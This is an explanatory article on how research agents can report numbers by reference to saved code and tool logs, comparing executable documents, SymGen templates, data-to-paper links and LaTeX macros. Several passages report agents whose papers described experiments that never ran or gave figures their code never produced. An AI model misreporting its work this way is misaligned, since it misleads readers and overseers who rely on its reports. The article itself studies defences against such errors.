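# Agent-written scientific reports whose numbers come from saved code and tool logs

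## What does it mean for an agent to report by reference?

A research agent is a language model that runs code and other tools over many steps and then writes up the results. The model usually generates the numbers in the write-up, such as accuracies, energies, error bars and p-values, the same way it generates the words. When an agent reports by reference, it instead writes a pointer where each number belongs, and ordinary software looks up the stored result and fills in the digits.

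A careful reader could check either kind of report in a minute if it had only two numbers. Hardly anyone will check a report on a run of several hours and hundreds of tool calls, and agents' record so far is poor. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that never took place or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

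### How agents usually write up

When an agent calls a tool, the text the tool returns enters the model's context, the input from which it generates its next words. To write the report, the model retypes results from that context, or from files it reads back in, as prose and tables.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent goes through the complete experimental output and outlines a paper, and then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turns the outline into a full text section by section. The model may also be copying from something shorter than the original output. When output is too long for the model's context, the system in *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for replicating studies in social and behavioural science, keeps the first 2,000 lines and prompts the agent to rewrite the analysis script to print a compact summary.

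Developers know that retyping numbers is risky, and they commonly respond by telling the model to be careful. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song et al., 2026) describes a Google system that turns an idea summary and an experiment log into a finished manuscript. A single model call drafts most of the paper, and its prompt includes the instruction "Do not hallucinate numbers. Use the exact values provided in the log." A later agent revises the draft, using a prompt that calls the log the ground truth and requires all numerical claims to be verified against it.

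These are sensible instructions, and a good model may follow them nearly every time, but the system does not check numbers the way it checks citations. It looks up each candidate paper in Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific literature, and discards any that it cannot match. The rule on numbers is only a line in a prompt, so a reader with the finished PDF cannot tell which figures the model copied correctly.

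Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, calls this a presentation-layer problem, because the system may retrieve the right value and still show the wrong one. In Solatorio's example, a model gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the World Bank's published figure is 5.7%. Better data would not help there, because the data were correct and the error was introduced in writing.

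### One sentence, written two ways

The following example is invented. Someone asks a research agent which of two changes to a protein does more harm to its stability. In the variant A42V, valine replaces alanine at position 42; in G88S, serine replaces glycine at position 88. The agent calls a stability predictor, a program that estimates how much each change weakens the folded protein. The predictor answers in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and a higher value means a less stable protein. The agent's twelfth and thirteenth tool calls look like this:

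```
call 12   predict_stability("A42V")   ->   1.37 kcal/mol
call 13   predict_stability("G88S")   ->   2.05 kcal/mol
```

These two lines belong to the run log, the stored record of what each program or tool call returned. Now the agent writes its finding in the usual way:

```
G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol, 0.68 more than A42V.
```

Both figures here are typed numbers, meaning the model wrote them out itself. It copied 2.05 from the run log, but 0.68 appears nowhere in the log. That figure is a derived value, a number calculated from stored results. In this version, the model wrote it down without using a program to calculate it, and it happens to be correct.

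By reference, the same sentence looks like this in the agent's draft:

```
G88S is destabilised by {{ call_13.ddg }} kcal/mol,
{{ (call_13.ddg - call_12.ddg) | round(2) }} more than A42V.
```

`ddg` is a common abbreviation for a change in folding energy. The double braces follow the notation that the SymGen method prompts language models to use (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*). The expression in the first pair of braces is a reference, a pointer that ties one number in the text to one stored result. The second pair holds two references and a subtraction. The renderer, the software that turns this draft into the document the reader sees, replaces each pair of braces with a value, and the output matches the typed sentence exactly.

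The `round(2)` is needed because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. An ordinary program that subtracts 1.37 from 2.05 gets 0.6799999999999997, so somebody has to decide how many digits to print. A reviewer can see that decision in the draft with references, but in the typed version the model does the arithmetic and the rounding without showing either.

A reference covers only the value. The model still types the text around it, including the variants' names and the digits in them, the unit, and the words "destabilised" and "more than".

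### Which link the reference replaces

Any computed number in a scientific report stands near the end of a chain:

```
data -> code -> stored output -> NUMBER IN THE TEXT -> sentence
                              ^
                              typed:         the model copies the digits
                              by reference:  the renderer copies the digits
```

For the 2.05, the data are the protein and the substitution, and the code is the predictor together with the script that called it. The stored output is the log entry for call 13, which is followed by the number printed on the page and then the claim that uses it. Report by reference changes only the third arrow, from the stored output to the printed number. If the predictor is bad, or the agent gave it the wrong protein, the renderer will print the bad value exactly.

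A reported number's provenance is the recorded path back to the run, code and data that produced it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines the word more broadly, as any information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, provided it helps someone judge the thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Complete provenance helps readers judge a number but doesn't guarantee that the number is correct.

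*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that produces manuscripts in which a reader can click on a number in the results to see a note with its formula. Links lead from the note to the table that supplied the inputs, then to the output file behind the table, and finally to the lines of code that wrote the file.

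When an agent types a number into its report, nothing links that number to the log. If both contain 2.05, the reader has to infer that the report's value came from the log. That is usually true, but sometimes the number has no source. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent's report that gave an energy of 596 picojoules, a value the agent's code never produced.

The third arrow involves both choosing the stored result that belongs in the sentence and copying its digits. The renderer does only the copying. If the model writes `call_12` instead of `call_13`, the document will wrongly state that G88S is destabilised by 1.37 kcal/mol, and the link will still lead to a real log entry.

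An agent can report by reference only if there is a stored record worth referring to. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a fairly thorough one. The agent's records are under version control and append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. They include every call to an outside service with its request, response and cost, a list of cryptographic fingerprints of the files, and a single entry point that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model. Any system that claims to report by reference can be tested by checking whether its numbers can be regenerated with the language model switched off. But in this setup the research agent itself keeps the records, so a successful rebuild shows that the report agrees with the record, not that the record is true.

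Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, state the principle in its strictest form. Under their rules, nobody types a reported number by hand, and a script assembles the manuscript from registered sources. Each quantitative statement must trace to a true source, not a retyped copy. A second program then repeats the build in a clean environment and compares the result with the original manuscript byte for byte.

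### Computed, inserted, or typed and checked

Systems that try to keep a report's numbers tied to its results use one of three designs, and each produces a different version of the protein sentence.

In one design, the report is an executable document, a file of text and code such as a notebook, which computes the number when someone runs it. Scientists were writing these documents before research agents were. Quarto, a system for publishing them, lets a writer put a variable in a sentence. In an example from Quarto's *Inline Code*, a code block sets `radius` to 5, and `{python} radius` in the sentence that follows prints as 5. For the protein report, a code block would call the predictor and store the answer as `g88s`, and the sentence would contain `{python} g88s`. The *Example Quarto manuscript* (2022) calls this the "killer feature" of computed manuscripts because an author can no longer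 enter an incorrect number or forget to update one when new data arrive.

Each run updates the value but not the words around it, so the two can stop matching. Suppose the predictor's developers release a new version, and on the next run it returns 1.20 for G88S while A42V stays at 1.37. G88S will then appear in the document as destabilised by 1.20 kcal/mol, "-0.17 more than A42V".

The second design inserts the number from a log, so nothing runs again when the software builds the document. The renderer finds the entry for call 13 and prints what the predictor returned at the time. This suits tools that are slow or expensive, or that give a slightly different answer on each call. SymGen is the simplest version. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give the model a table of data, the model writes the names of fields, and a parser substitutes the values. A reference to a field that does not exist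 can come out as "undefined". They built SymGen for text about data that someone already trusts, such as basketball statistics, but readers can't yet trust a research agent's log in the same way.

The third design lets the model type the number and has a program check it afterwards. This is not strictly report by reference, because the digits come from the model, but it addresses the same gap. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a number registry, a list of all the values the experiments produced, which the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent has written its draft, a program extracts every numeric claim and looks for a match in the registry. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document. Elsewhere, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

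A checker whose registry holds only 1.37 and 2.05 would accept the 2.05 in the protein sentence and reject a slip such as 2.50. It would also reject 0.68, the correct difference between the two values, because no experiment returned it. For 0.68 to pass, either the agent has to run the subtraction as code and store the result, or the checker has to compute differences between stored values.

Solatorio's protocol also checks numbers the model types itself, with a milder penalty for a mismatch. The model writes each number with a pointer to its source value, and the renderer compares the two under a declared rule, such as exact equality or equality after rounding. If they match, the renderer marks the number as verified; otherwise it still shows the number, but without the mark and possibly with a warning.

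Real systems mix the designs. In data-to-paper, the software labels every number in the results it shows the model. To quote a result directly, the model types the digits inside a hyperlink to the label, and a program checks that each number has a link and that the link's target matches the label. For derived values, the model can write a formula, which the software replaces with its value when it compiles the paper. In the protein sentence, the model would type the 2.05 inside a link and could write a formula for the 0.68.

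For each design, we need to find out which errors it prevents, which it misses, how much computing and reviewers' time it takes, and how much it limits the agent's freedom to write sentences that nobody planned for when they set up the log. A renderer that looks up call 13 cannot turn 2.05 into 2.50, and we know this from how it works, without an experiment. But the reference may still point to the wrong call, the predictor script may return a made-up constant, or the agent may add that G88S stops the protein from folding at all, which 2.05 kcal/mol does not establish.

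## How do executable documents compute the numbers in their text?

Executable documents calculate the numbers in their sentences each time someone builds them. People developed them decades before research agents existed, for human authors, who also miscopy results and forget to update them.

### From explaining programs to computing reports

The practice of mixing prose and code in one file goes back to 1984, when Knuth published *Literate Programming*. He wanted better documentation and argued that programmers should concentrate on explaining to people what they want a computer to do. In his system, WEB, the programmer writes a single source file. A tool called TANGLE extracts a runnable program from it, and a tool called WEAVE produces a typeset explanation. Because both come from the same file, the explanation always shows the code that runs.

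WEAVE typesets the program but doesn't run it, so the author still has to type any results that appear in the explanation. Knuth's worked example prints the first thousand prime numbers in pages of 50 rows and 4 columns, and Knuth writes in the commentary that they will fill five pages. If someone cut the rows to 25, the program would print ten pages, but the commentary's figure of five would not change.

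*Sweave, Part I* (Leisch, 2002) later applied the idea to the results in statistical reports. Statisticians usually analysed their data first and then wrote a report around the finished numbers and graphs, so if they corrected the data, they had to go back through the report. Sweave lets the author put code in R, a statistics language, into a document written for the typesetting system LaTeX. When the author processes the file, R runs each piece of code in order and Sweave inserts the resulting tables and graphs.

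Sweave can also insert a single value into a sentence. Leisch's example uses a dataset of heart and body weights in cats. The source file contains `\Sexpr{nrow(cats)} cats`, where `nrow` counts the rows of the dataset, and the finished report says "144 cats". Two similar expressions produce the counts of 47 females and 97 males. Leisch did this to avoid hard-coding the size of the dataset. If more cats are added, rerunning Sweave and LaTeX updates all three counts.

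The computed numbers in that example are right, but the typed text in its next sentence wrongly describes a regression of heart weight as "by sex and gender". The code fits heart weight against body weight and sex.

Later tools kept Leisch's mechanism and made it easier to use. The R package knitr succeeded Sweave, and R Markdown let authors write in Markdown, a much simpler notation than LaTeX. Jupyter, released in 2013, came from interactive work, where an analyst runs a few lines at a time and sees the result underneath. Its developers wanted to make data analysis easier to document, share and reproduce, according to Pimentel, Murta and colleagues in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019). Quarto now lets authors use one notation for computed values in R, Python and Julia, and still accepts knitr's older notation.

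### What happens when the document renders

A Quarto file is plain text, with blocks of code, called cells, between the paragraphs. The renderer turns it into a finished report in five steps:

1. It starts a fresh session, with no values left over from earlier work.
2. It runs the code cells from top to bottom.
3. The session holds the results in named variables.
4. Wherever the prose contains an inline expression, meaning a short piece of code inside a sentence, the renderer replaces it with the value.
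5. It writes out the document as a web page, PDF or similar file.

Quarto's *Tutorial* describes the code as part of the document itself, and the renderer runs it again every time. Here is the sentence about the two protein variants as a Quarto fragment:

````
```{python}
from predictor import predict_stability

variant = "G88S"
base    = predict_stability("A42V")
test    = predict_stability(variant)

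test_text = f"{test:.2f}"
gap_text  = f"{test - base:.2f}"
```

`{python} variant` is destabilised by `{python} test_text` kcal/mol,
`{python} gap_text` more than A42V. Serine at position 88 is the
worse of the two changes.
````

The code cell calls the predictor twice and prepares two pieces of text, where `.2f` means two decimal places. Quarto advises authors to do this work in the cell and keep inline expressions to simple values, partly because the inline mechanism is incompatible with some Python libraries. The fragment renders as:

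```
G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol, 0.68 more than A42V. Serine at
position 88 is the worse of the two changes.
```

Now suppose the author wants to report a different variant, L61P, in which proline replaces leucine at position 61. The only edit is to the line that sets `variant`. The predictor returns 3.12 for L61P, and the next render gives:

```
L61P is destabilised by 3.12 kcal/mol, 1.75 more than A42V. Serine at
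position 88 is the worse of the two changes.
```

| Part of the text | How it got there | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant's name | inline expression | G88S | L61P |
| Its effect on stability | inline expression | 2.05 | 3.12 |
| Difference from A42V | inline expression | 0.68 | 1.75 |
| Name of the comparison variant | typed | A42V | A42V |
| Position in the last sentence | typed | 88 | 88 (now wrong) |

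Every value written as an expression changed, including the derived one, while the typed text stayed the same. The typed "A42V" is still correct only because nobody changed the first call to the predictor. Quarto's output doesn't show which values were computed, so a typed 2.05 would have looked the same as a computed one.

The cell correctly subtracts the full values before rounding, but the printed difference can puzzle a reader because it may not match the printed values. If the predictor had returned 2.046 and 1.374, the report would print 2.05, 1.37 and a difference of 0.67, although the two printed values differ by 0.68.

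Inline expressions generally don't work in the settings at the top of a Quarto file, including the title, or in the ordinary option for a figure caption. Quarto offers another way to write a computed caption. But the author would probably just type the number in a title such as "G88S costs 2.05 kcal/mol", and that is the number most readers will see.

Re-running the code also means the same source file can produce different reports. *Rxiv-Maker* (2025), which describes a tool for building scientific preprints, contains a script that fetches the latest public data on submissions to the preprint server arXiv, calculates statistics and inserts them in the text. If the paper is built a month later, the totals will be higher. That suits a report meant to stay current, but a scientific claim usually refers to one dataset at one time, so the author has to save the data as well as the code. Each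 build also repeats the computation, which is fine for two quick predictions but impractical for a week of model training.

### Why a saved notebook doesn't guarantee its numbers

An ordinary Jupyter notebook holds code, results and text in one file, but Jupyter itself doesn't link the numbers in the text to the results of the code. It displays a text cell as formatted prose and calculates nothing in it, so an analyst who writes "G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol" there has to type the number by hand.

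Add-ons can let Jupyter run code inside the text. The *Example Quarto manuscript* lists Jupyter Book, an extension to Jupyter, among the tools that do this. Quarto also evaluates inline expressions in a notebook, but only if the author tells it to execute the notebook while rendering. The usual notebook editors don't evaluate these expressions. Quarto always evaluates them in its own file format.

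Many scientific notebooks contain little prose that could include computed numbers. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) categorized the contents of text cells and found mostly section headings and descriptions of what the code does, with very little scientific narrative. If the narrative is in a separate paper, someone still has to copy the numbers into it from the notebook.

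The results under the code cells can be wrong too, even though a computer produced them. Jupyter lets users run cells in any order and as often as they like, and numbers each cell by when it last ran. Pimentel and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a counter:

```
In [1]:   co = 0
In [3]:   co += 1
In [4]:   co
Out[4]:   2
```

The code sets `co` to 0, adds 1, and displays 2 because the user ran the middle cell twice. The notebook kept only the number of the second run, so the only sign of the first is the missing 2 in the cell numbering. Anyone who runs the file from top to bottom will get 1. Programmers call this hidden state, meaning that the session contains something the visible code doesn't explain. Deleting a cell after running it, or editing one without running it again, has the same effect. Of the notebooks whose running order the team could reconstruct, about 36% had cells out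 of order and 77% had at least one gap in the numbering. A gap is only a warning sign, since the missing run may have changed nothing.

Saved outputs go stale for a similar reason. Jupyter stores each cell's last result in the file, so if a user reruns only half the cells, the rest keep their old results. The notebook then looks like one continuous analysis, although its results come from different runs.

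A notebook file doesn't record the versions of the packages it uses. Authors can list them in a separate file, but if they don't, the same code may later fail or give a different result.

A render that starts from an empty session and runs all the code in order removes hidden state and stale outputs, provided the tool doesn't reuse saved results. Some newer notebooks address the same faults while the user is working. In marimo, a Python notebook, changing a cell re-runs the cells that depend on it. *Plainbook* (2026) describes a notebook organised around plain-language descriptions of each step. The notebook saves the values before and after every cell, so a user can edit a step and re-run it from the correct starting point. Both designs keep the saved results in line with the code, but a number typed in the commentary can still be wrong.

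### What happened when researchers re-ran public notebooks

Two large studies show how often saved notebooks fail to reproduce their results. Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run 863,878 of them. They installed the packages each project declared, or a standard scientific collection if it declared none. They then ran the cells in their original order and allowed five minutes per notebook.

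Public GitHub projects include a lot of coursework and practice code that was not meant to last. To study notebooks that matter more for science, Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, for articles mentioning both Jupyter and GitHub. They found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 publications and tried to run 15,817 of the Python notebooks.

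| | Pimentel and colleagues | Samuel and Mietchen |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks attempted | 863,878 | 15,817 |
| Ran without errors | 24.11% | 7.61% |
| Ran and gave the same results | 4.03% | 5.56% |
| Same results, as a share of those that ran | about 17% | about 73% |

The last row looks much better for the published biomedical notebooks, but the two shares aren't directly comparable. Pimentel and colleagues compared outputs character by character, so a printed date or a memory address could count as a different result, which makes their 4% a strict figure. When the team later tried other set-ups and ignored such differences, and even changes in images, its best rate was still only about 15% of attempted notebooks.

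Most of the biomedical notebooks failed before producing any numbers to compare. Samuel and Mietchen could not install the declared packages for 5,429 of the 15,817 notebooks. Another 6,588 stopped because a package was missing or would not load, and 1,249 stopped because a file was missing or unreadable. Only 390 stopped on an undefined variable, the error you would expect if cells were saved in the wrong order.

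The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more relevant to a reader checking a report. At most one of them came from a project that declared its packages in a standard file, compared with several hundred of the 879 that matched. Samuel and Mietchen suspect changed package versions, and also mention random functions, changing data and cells that the original author ran repeatedly or in another order. Some differences may be trivial, because their count includes things like cell numbers.

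This evidence comes from notebooks that people wrote, mostly before research agents existed, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to agents. An agent's developers can save the whole software environment, have a separate process run the notebook as soon as the agent finishes, and reject it if it fails, but they have to actually take these steps. Plausible outputs in a notebook show that some code ran at some point, but showing that the saved code produces those outputs requires re-execution, in which someone runs the code independently and compares the results.

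### Do agents that use notebooks compute their reports?

An inline expression puts a value from the session directly into the report's text, so the reader doesn't have to compare the digits with the code's output. An agent can instead type every number in the report and deliver a working notebook alongside it. Linking each sentence to the relevant cell makes those numbers easier to check, but the reader still has to open the cell and compare the digits.

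*Point, Revise, Review* (2026) presents marimo-lens, a tool that works with an agent inside a live marimo notebook. A person marks something in an output, such as a suspicious point on a chart, and asks about it. The tool traces the mark to the cell that produced the output, the agent changes or runs code, and the new evidence appears in the notebook. The demonstration consists of three such requests about an open dataset from the National Gallery of Art. The person interprets the evidence, so there is no agent-written report whose numbers could differ from the code's output.

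*MaRGen* (2025) produces a finished report, though on market research rather than science. The model drafts it in Markdown with embedded blocks of Python, which a script extracts and runs to draw the figures. The model then rewrites the draft in LaTeX, replacing each block with a pointer to the finished image. The charts come from code, but the model generates the prose from its research history and generates it again during the conversion, so a number in the text could change at either step. Nothing in the build itself would detect a mismatch between the text and a chart.

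For scientific papers, the closest case is Ifargan and colleagues' data-to-paper. It can compute derived values from formulas the language model writes, but the model itself types the results it quotes directly, inside checked links.

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works on sentences somebody has already written. The tool uses a language model to find phrases that could be computed from the data, and tries to write a query that returns the same phrase. If it succeeds, the query replaces the typed text, and readers can hover over the phrase to see the data it was computed from.

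Besides numbers, the tool looks for comparisons such as "better than", superlatives such as "largest" and descriptions of trends such as "growing". In the protein report, a query could select "more" or "less", which would prevent a sentence like "-0.17 more than A42V". A human author supervises this work, and the tool doesn't plan experiments and report on them as a research agent would.

None of these four systems has an agent write a scientific report as a fully executable document, with every result in the prose an inline expression. An agent that can write Python and Markdown can do this in a Quarto file. Readers need the report's source to check whether an agent has done so. For example, the renderer supplied the number in the sentence about G88S if the source has `{python} test_text` there, but the model typed it if the source has `2.05`, regardless of how good the accompanying notebook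 is.

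## How can a model write a sentence without typing its numbers?

If the results already exist in a log or a table, the model can write the name of a stored value instead of an inline expression that recomputes it. Software then fills in the number.

People wrote templates by hand long before language models. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues cite systems going back to 1983 that filled the gaps in prewritten sentences with data. Careful templates can guarantee that the text invents nothing, but somebody has to write them for each subject, and the output may sound robotic. The language-model version of the idea starts with SymGen (short for symbolically grounded generation), which the same team released in 2023. It has a language model write a new template for each dataset.

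### Field names in place of values

A SymGen draft mixes ordinary words with the names of data fields (f), which rendering replaces with their values (v):

```
data       (f1, v1), (f2, v2), (f3, v3)
draft      word  word  f2  word  f1  word
rendered   word  word  v2  word  v1  word
```

For the two protein variants, the model could receive this:

```
{"data": {
   "a42v": {"name": "A42V", "ddg": 1.37},
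   "g88s": {"name": "G88S", "ddg": 2.05}}}
```

It would then write:

```
{{ data.g88s.name }} is destabilised by {{ data.g88s.ddg }} kcal/mol,
{{ (data.g88s.ddg - data.a42v.ddg) | round(2) }} more than
{{ data.a42v.name }}.
```

The double braces come from Jinja, a language programmers use to fill in web pages and other documents. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues think training data contains enough templated text for models to write it without extra preparation, and the team didn't have to experiment much with prompts. Here the variants' names are references too, so each name can come from the same record as its number, although the model can still pair them incorrectly.

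In the experiments, SymGen worked poorly on basketball data that stored most values in long lists, until the team gave every value a descriptive path. A model handles `data.box_score.shabazz_napier.fgm` (field goals made by one player) better than `data.box_scores[1][5]`, probably because writing out the path makes it specify which value it needs. A research agent's results may therefore be harder to cite correctly if its log stores them as `call_12` and `call_13` rather than `a42v.ddg` and `g88s.ddg`.

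The team tried two prompting methods. In the direct method, the model writes the references straight away. In the indirect method, it first writes ordinary text with typed numbers and then rewrites it with references. The indirect method generates roughly twice as much text, so it costs more, and the team used it only with GPT-4 because GPT-3.5 tended to skip the first step.

### Does the text get worse?

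Writing in field names could make a model's prose clumsier or less complete. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of text, comparing SymGen with the same model typing everything itself:

- short biographies of fictional people
- summaries of 100 basketball games, each with about 640 data fields on average
- obituaries of 167 famous scientists, including versions with deliberately false facts, to see whether the model would follow its data or its memory

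They scored the biographies and summaries with BLEU, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely the wording matches a reference text. For the obituaries, GPT-3.5 answered questions using only the finished text, and the score is the share of its answers that matched the data.

| Task | Model and prompt | Typed values | References, direct | References, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BLEU) | GPT-3.5, no examples | 31.2 | 26.6 | not used |
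| Biographies (BLEU) | GPT-4, two examples | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball (BLEU) | GPT-3.5, one example | 12.3 | 9.1 | not used |
| Basketball (BLEU) | GPT-4, one example | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Obituaries (correct answers) | GPT-3.5, two examples | 79.3% | 78.6% | not used |

References did little harm to the simpler texts once the model had examples to follow, and GPT-4's biographies scored higher with references. The basketball summaries got somewhat worse. BLEU measures similarity of wording, so a summary can lose points even if all its numbers are correct. The obituary scores fell slightly, partly because the SymGen versions left out more facts and the test counted a missing fact as a wrong answer.

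Some drafts also failed to render properly. Depending on the task and model, up to 4% of texts contained "undefined" where a reference had failed. More serious syntax errors stopped the parser and lost the whole text, which happened to 2 of the 100 basketball summaries that GPT-4 wrote indirectly with one example. A reader can see these failures at once, but not a 2.05 that the model has mistyped as 2.50.

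SymGen also left some numbers for the model to type. One sample summary in the prompt gives a final score of 99-92 as two references, then calls the game a "seven-point win" in ordinary words. GPT-4 typed that a fictional philosopher had "five children" and used a reference only for the list of their names. Both typed numbers are correct.

All this work used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models are much stronger and would probably write fewer broken references, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

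### How often did the references point to the right field?

A reference can print the right digits but point to the wrong field. In a basketball game, for example, 12 might be one player's points and another player's rebounds. To check for this, three SymGen authors judged every reference in summaries of 20 games. They found that 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.52% of GPT-4's pointed to the field the sentence was about.

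They also tried adding the links afterwards, with a program that searched the finished text for each value in the data. Only 35% to 46% of those links were right, because many fields share the same value. A matching number is weak evidence of where the number came from, so it's better to have the model record the source while it writes.

SymGen's accuracy figures are impressive, but they come from tidy data in which every field has a clear name and appears once. The people who designed the method also produced the figures, though the three judges worked independently and agreed 97.8% of the time.

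### What did the links do for human checkers?

SymGen's main purpose was to make checking easier. The finished page highlights every value that came from a reference, and hovering over one shows its field and the matching table cell. AIwire (2024) reported that checkers need to examine the text without highlights more closely.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each of them four basketball summaries, two with highlights and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, which the team made by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most two units. Participants had to decide whether each summary agreed with the table, and they earned a bonus for correct answers.

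| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

People with links finished about 20% faster and were more confident in their answers, but they were no more likely to find the errors. That's a little surprising, since every planted error was a wrong reference and the pop-up label would have shown the wrong field name. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points, and hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

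The time saving is useful and might be larger for a long scientific report, where finding the source of a number takes more than scrolling down a table. But participants were more confident without being more accurate, which could be a problem if reviewers check a linked report less thoroughly. The study tested members of the public on short texts, so we can't infer from it how a biochemist would handle a forty-page report written by an agent.

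### Derived values

The 0.68 in the protein sentence needs a calculation, and SymGen lets the model write one inside the braces. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested how well this works on 200 school-level maths problems. They also used a harder version, in which one number in each problem becomes a large random number of up to seven digits. GPT-4 solved them in three ways:

| Method | Ordinary numbers | Large numbers |
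|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, with typed arithmetic | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| SymGen, with expressions inside the text | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Writing a program and running it | 95.0% | 79.5% |

Passing the calculation to software raised the score by 11 points when the numbers were hard but made no difference when they were easy. On the hard numbers, a full program did slightly better still, probably because Jinja offers fewer operations than a programming language. Some of the failures came from reasonable statements that Jinja doesn't allow, such as setting three variables equal to one another at once.

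An expression can also contain a mistake. In one of the published error examples, the model added 1 to values it should have left alone. Software will calculate `{{ data.g88s.ddg + 1 }}` and print 3.05, but the draft shows the "+ 1", so a reviewer can see the error.

### From tables to research papers

*Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (MIT News, 2024) reported that SymGen worked only with tables, and its developers planned to extend it to ordinary text and test it with physicians on clinical summaries. A research agent has to produce its own data, then cite numbers from many output files.

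Later systems have adapted the idea. Solatorio's protocol has the model type each number and attach a pointer, while Piscitelli and colleagues replace phrases in existing text. The most complete design for an agent that does its own analysis is data-to-paper, which Ifargan and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *NEJM AI* that December.

data-to-paper takes a dataset through 17 fixed steps, from exploring the data to assembling the manuscript. Each step is a separate conversation with the model, and the software chooses which earlier outputs to include. This makes it possible to know which numbers the model has in front of it when it starts writing the results:

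1. The model writes analysis code. The software runs the code and saves its output files.
2. The model writes more code, which turns the output into the paper's tables.
3. Before the model writes the Results section, the software attaches a unique label to every number in the outputs it is about to show.
4. The model writes the section and wraps every number in a hyperlink to the matching label.
5. If it needs a number that the outputs don't contain, it has to write `[unknown]`.
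6. A program checks that every number has a link and that the link matches a label. It sends any faults back to the model for correction.
7. The software compiles the paper, works out the formulas and adds an appendix that explains them.

For the protein example, the model would see something like this, where `\hypertarget` is the LaTeX command for a place that a link can lead to:

```
A42V    \hypertarget{R1}{1.37}
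G88S    \hypertarget{R2}{2.05}
```

It would write:

```
G88S is destabilised by \hyperlink{R2}{2.05} kcal/mol,
\num(\hyperlink{R2}{2.05} - \hyperlink{R1}{1.37},
     "difference between G88S and A42V") more than A42V.
```

The labels R1 and R2 are invented, but the structure follows Ifargan and colleagues' description. `\num` takes a formula and a short explanation, and here it prints 0.68 after rounding. Medical papers often need such calculations to convert the coefficients from a common type of statistical model into odds ratios, which are easier to interpret. A coefficient of 0.5 becomes an odds ratio of about 1.65, and the language model can use `\num` to write the conversion as a formula without calculating the result itself.

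A reader who doubts the 0.68 can click through to its formula in the Notes appendix, then to the 2.05 and 1.37 in the table, and from there to the output file and the code.

The `[unknown]` rule gives a model something to write when it lacks a number and may otherwise invent one. If the software finds this placeholder, it abandons the whole run instead of publishing an incomplete paper. That can waste about an hour, the length of a run, but a missing result probably means that an earlier step went wrong. The rule works only if the model writes the placeholder when it doesn't have the number.

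### Why data-to-paper is a hybrid

SymGen's draft doesn't contain the digits 2.05, but in data-to-paper's draft the model types them and software verifies the link around them. The model can therefore still miscopy a number. If it typed `\hyperlink{R2}{2.50}`, the label would be real, and the software could catch the error only by comparing the digits as well as the label. The same is true of the numbers inside a `\num` formula, where only the result comes entirely from software.

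This also matters when someone repeats the analysis. If a new version of the predictor returns 1.20 for G88S, a SymGen draft will print 1.20 at the next render, but the data-to-paper draft will still contain 2.05 until the model rewrites the sentence.

When the model types the numbers itself, the draft reads like an ordinary paper, and the actual values are in the sentence as the model chooses its next words. This makes comparisons easier to write than they are with references alone.

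It's hard to say how many errors the links prevent, because most of the manuscripts that Ifargan and colleagues checked for accuracy date from before they added the links. The design also relies on a narrow kind of research, in which data-to-paper tests hypotheses on existing data and produces only text and tables. Technion Kishony Lab's *data-to-paper* page recommends the software for relatively simple goals and datasets. An agent that chooses its own tools over hundreds of calls would produce far more numbers to label and have no fixed step at which to label them.

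### Macros and tables filled from result files

Many scientists already write papers in LaTeX, which has a simpler way to refer to a value by name. A macro is a command that LaTeX replaces with text wherever it appears. A script can read the stored results and write a small file of macros:

```
\newcommand{\ddgAV}{1.37}
\newcommand{\ddgGS}{2.05}
\newcommand{\ddgGap}{0.68}
```

The manuscript loads this file, and the model writes:

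```
G88S is destabilised by \ddgGS{} kcal/mol, \ddgGap{} more than A42V.
```

The names look odd because an ordinary LaTeX command can contain only letters, so `\ddgG88S` wouldn't work. The sentence is easy to read because the script does the subtraction and rounding. But the agent has to extend the script every time it wants a new difference or percentage, whereas SymGen lets it write the calculation in the sentence itself. A misspelled macro normally stops LaTeX with an error, but automated builds often set LaTeX to continue past errors, which may leave a gap in the PDF where the number should be.

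An agent that can edit the file defining the macros could type a number there, and the manuscript would look the same. Each build should therefore run the script and overwrite the file.

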